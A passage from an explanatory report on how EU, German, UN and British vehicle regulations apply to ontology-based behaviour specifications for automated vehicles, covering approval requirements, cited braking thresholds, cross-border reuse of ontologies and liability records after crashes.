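ISO/PAS 8800 might apply to the ontology itself. Nolte and colleagues read its definition of an AI model as including expert systems that draw logical inferences from an ontology, but not systems that merely follow predefined rules. A system that uses an OWL ontology with SWRL rules does both, so it is hard to tell whether the definition covers it. The question matters mainly if the reasoner runs in the vehicle, rather than only being used during development to check the specification.

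### The EU regulation and the pedestrian crossing

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, which a manufacturer needs before it can sell a model of vehicle. It covers fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. On traffic law, it requires only that the driving system comply with the "traffic rules of the country of operation". It leaves the manufacturer to interpret words like "recognisably".

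The regulation is more specific about scenarios. Its table of example events includes a pedestrian crossing the road inside a crosswalk and another crossing outside it, with yielding, decelerating and stopping as the suggested responses to both. These are almost exactly scenarios A and B from the 2024 trial. A team that had started from this table would have tried scenario B.

It also offers a better legal reason for stopping in scenario B. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. This applies during any maneuver and does not require a zebra crossing. The developers could have linked the stop to this provision instead of stretching section 26 of the German traffic regulation to cover people away from the crossing.

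If a pedestrian was hidden from view, the vehicle meets the collision requirement by reducing its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and still pass. The regulation also requires anticipatory behaviour towards hidden pedestrians, and section 26 requires moderate speed at an occupied crossing, so meeting the collision requirement doesn't prove that the car drove lawfully.

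### Numbers with a legal source

Salem and colleagues objected that formal traffic rules contain numbers nobody can trace. The EU regulation supplies a few that a developer can cite. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left is longer than a threshold. For vehicles without standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation's figures fit this formula:

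```
threshold = v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²)  +  0.1 s  +  (0.3 s) / 2
```

Here v_rel is how much faster the automated vehicle is than the other vehicle, 6 m/s² is its assumed deceleration, 0.1 seconds is the delay before it brakes, and 0.3 seconds is the time it takes to reach full braking. If the other vehicle is 20 km/h slower, the threshold is 0.71 seconds, or a gap of about 4 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

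A manufacturer may depart from such values, but the law then requires it to document its assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. The law also requires written evidence, for instance from accident research or observed driving, for the assumptions the manufacturer makes when it turns a general scenario into one with exact values.

The duty is less definite for interpretations of traffic law. The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover how the system decides what to do "in compliance with national traffic rules". The approval authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable and logical. These provisions do not oblige the manufacturer to link each maneuver to a section of a traffic code, or to record that the system treats everyone near a crossing as wanting to cross, though both are good practice.

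The authority also doesn't hold much of the analysis in its files. The manufacturer may keep confidential material on its own premises, as long as it makes the material available for inspection and keeps it for ten years after production ends.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, adds tests of particular traffic rules for automated parking. In one, a car leaving its parking space has to give way to a passing vehicle. In another, two vehicles reach a junction at about the same time. The approval authority sets the pass criteria, so it also has to decide what "giving way" means. The amendment makes unlimited production of self-parking vehicles possible, whereas the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations per type per year.

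### German law is stricter than anyone can meet

Germany also has a national route to approval. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a manufacturer applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority. The application includes a functional description of the vehicle, a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The authority can ask for further information, and after approval it can demand access to software and algorithms. It could presumably ask for a behaviour specification too.

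Any later change to the vehicle needs approval before the manufacturer uses it. Suppose a court decides that people facing away from a crossing don't recognisably want to use it, and the manufacturer changes its rule to match. A traceable specification would help the manufacturer show the authority which maneuvers the new rule affects and why.

The ordinance also requires the automated vehicle to assume, when it predicts what other road users will do, that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s². Maierhofer and colleagues' safe-distance formula required 11 metres between two cars at 108 km/h, using braking values for which they gave no source. With the German figure for the car ahead and the EU figures for the automated car, the formula would require about 38 metres. Neither text prescribes this combination, but a reader could look up each figure and dispute its use.

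The law is much less clear about how safe and how law-abiding the vehicle must be. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the German, EU, UN and British texts. The German ordinance requires the authority to withdraw a permit if it cannot rule out danger to life or limb. Taken literally, this would forbid every vehicle, automated or not. Elsewhere the ordinance accepts an operating area as long as the vehicle doesn't significantly endanger people beyond the usual risk of local traffic. The version amended in May 2026 still contains both wordings.

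The German Road Traffic Act (StVG) raises a similar problem by requiring a driverless vehicle to be capable of complying with traffic rules by itself. Nolte and colleagues observe that, taken at face value, this means the vehicle could lose its permit over a single violation. The duty of mutual consideration in section 1 of the traffic regulation gives human drivers some room for judgement, but courts often decide only afterwards whether it applied. A developer who lets the car cross a solid line to pass an obstacle therefore takes a legal risk, however well they document the reason.

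The ordinance also refers to the wrong standard in places. Nolte and colleagues found that it requires at least three seconds before a possible collision at intersections, but allows exceptions after a safety evaluation under ISO 26262. That standard covers failures of electronics. If a car leaves too little time because somebody specified too small a gap, ISO 21448 applies instead.

Nolte and colleagues recommend wording that encourages developers to document the reasons for their trade-offs. The advice is sensible, though several of them developed the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, which produces such documentation.

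### The UN rules and the British Act at the end of 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the draft regulation, number 185, would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement objected within a six-month period ending in January 2027. A parallel Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate agreement that accommodates other certification systems.

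According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A specification that records reasons suits this approach, since a test result alone doesn't show why the manufacturer chose a behaviour.

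The same reports contain a good example of how much can depend on one definition. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. In an ontology, the proposal would take one line:

```
Animal ⊑ RoadUser
```

Every rule about road users would then apply to dogs, deer and wasps. A reasoner could list the affected rules in seconds, which would help people debating the definition.

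Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is less strict about violations than German law. According to Nolte and colleagues, a vehicle travels "legally" under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, and "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard. The government must set safety principles that ensure automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An ontology can't show that a risk is acceptably low, because the reasoner can't derive how often a real car will fail to perform the specified maneuver.

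Much of the Act depends on later rules, and Nolte and colleagues knew of none in early 2025. Since then, IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche*, a consultancy's news page, has reported legislation that reserves the description "self-driving" for authorised vehicles. This legislation protects buyers from misleading advertisements but doesn't specify how many infractions are acceptable, which developers would need to know.

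### One vehicle, many traffic laws

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the new UN rules should prevent fragmented national approaches. They harmonise vehicle approval but not traffic rules. The EU regulation likewise refers to each country's traffic rules and lets member states regulate how automated vehicles operate on their roads. A manufacturer with EU-wide approval therefore still needs to know what the car must do in each country.

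Even similarly worded laws can lead to different specifications, because German courts need not follow, for example, the Austrian decision on drivers in doubt at a crossing. The justification for crossing a solid line is based on the German act on regulatory offences, which doesn't apply in Austria.

The developer can still reuse much of the ontology, as the table shows.

| Part of the ontology | Use in another country |
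|---|---|
| Roads, lanes, vehicles, people, weather | Reuse |
| Cells around the vehicle | Reuse, but swap left and right in many rules where traffic keeps left |
| Maneuver options | Reuse, and add any that local law requires |
| Signs and markings | Check each one, even where countries have signed the same convention |
| Facts, such as "a pedestrian intends to cross" | Keep the name, review the conditions |
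| Rules leading to maneuvers | Analyse again under local law |
| Knowledge sources and interpretations | Replace |

The middle rows are the riskiest. If a German and an Austrian team both use a fact called "valid crossing", each may assume the other means the same signs. The reasoner won't detect a difference, for the same reason it didn't detect the two meanings of "near" in the 2024 trial.

An ontology shared between countries must contain only rules that hold in all of them, because OWL and SWRL don't let a country's own ontology override a shared rule. If the shared ontology has a rule that the car stops for everyone near a crossing, no Austrian or British addition can remove that stop. The developer therefore has to move a rule out of the shared ontology as soon as one country differs.

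A shuttle that crosses a border needs both countries' rules. Its developer could load only the rules for the country the scene is in, or add the country as a condition to every rule. If the developer left that condition off a German rule, the reasoner would also apply the rule in the Netherlands, and it would report an inconsistency only if the rule contradicted a Dutch one.

Some of these requirements also apply to systems that a driver must supervise. The UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, require designers to ensure that maneuvers the system initiates follow national traffic rules, though the driver remains responsible. If the driver initiates the maneuver, the system need not ensure that it is lawful.

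### A written assumption after a crash

Suppose an automated car crosses a solid line to get around a parked van and hits an oncoming motorcycle. Under the EU regulation, the car must record the start of an intentional lane crossing if it happens within 30 seconds before a detected collision. The record includes the time, the position, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. With a traceable specification, an investigator could use the software version to find the rule, and then the developer's argument that a blocked lane justifies crossing the line.

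That argument could help the manufacturer because it shows that the company considered the solid line, looked for a legal basis and set conditions, such as a free oncoming lane. If the sensors missed the motorcycle, the record also suggests that the sensors were at fault rather than the rule. But the same record could show that the company knew its legal basis was doubtful and still used the rule in every car it sold.

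How much a record of careful reasoning helps a manufacturer depends on the type of claim. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) examines liability under the StVG, the German Product Liability Act and general tort law. In tort, the injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The manufacturer then has to prove that it was not at fault, and evidence of careful reasoning can help. The Product Liability Act makes a producer liable for a defective product even without fault, and a rule can be dangerous even if the reasoning behind it was carefully recorded. The producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, given the state of science and technology, but this is hard to argue if the company's own file describes the danger.

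Assumptions that turn out to be false are probably the most damaging. A manufacturer might assume that adults a few metres from a crossing wait for the car, and then find from its monitoring that many don't. The record can then be used to show either that the company updated the rule in response, or that it knew about the problem for a year and did nothing.

Keeping no record of assumptions also carries legal risk. The EU regulation requires documentation, and the German authority must withdraw a permit if the manufacturer withholds data essential to the decision. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Giving false or misleading safety information is an offence under the British Act, but Nolte and colleagues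 note a possible defence for those who took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A dated file of assumptions would help support that defence.

### Would an authority accept an ontology?

No approval authority is known to have required or accepted an ontology as evidence. The EU regulation names three methods of safety analysis, including fault trees, and allows "any similar process". An ontology is not itself a hazard analysis, so it would have to support one, for example by showing how the developers derived the behaviour they analysed.

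The guidance for the UN rules is similarly flexible. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would state that its examples are not compulsory and that assessors judge each safety case on its merits. Another, from the European Commission, suggests four ways to judge whether a manufacturer's coverage is sufficient, none of them enough alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026): the operating environment, the vehicle's competencies, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road.

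Salem and colleagues connect three of the four in their ontologies and leave the fourth, competencies, to future work. A query could list every provision without a scenario, or every scenario in which no rule applies.

Nolte, Salem and their co-authors, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, write that ontologies for behaviour still need research and standardisation. Without a standard, each manufacturer would submit a different ontology, which assessors would have to learn. The EU regulation requires an argument that the authority can understand, and an assessor who doesn't read SWRL can't check one written in it, so the manufacturer would also need to supply the legal opinion and the derived maneuvers in prose. It should save the reasoner's results too, because the software may no longer run when somebody opens the file ten years after production ends.
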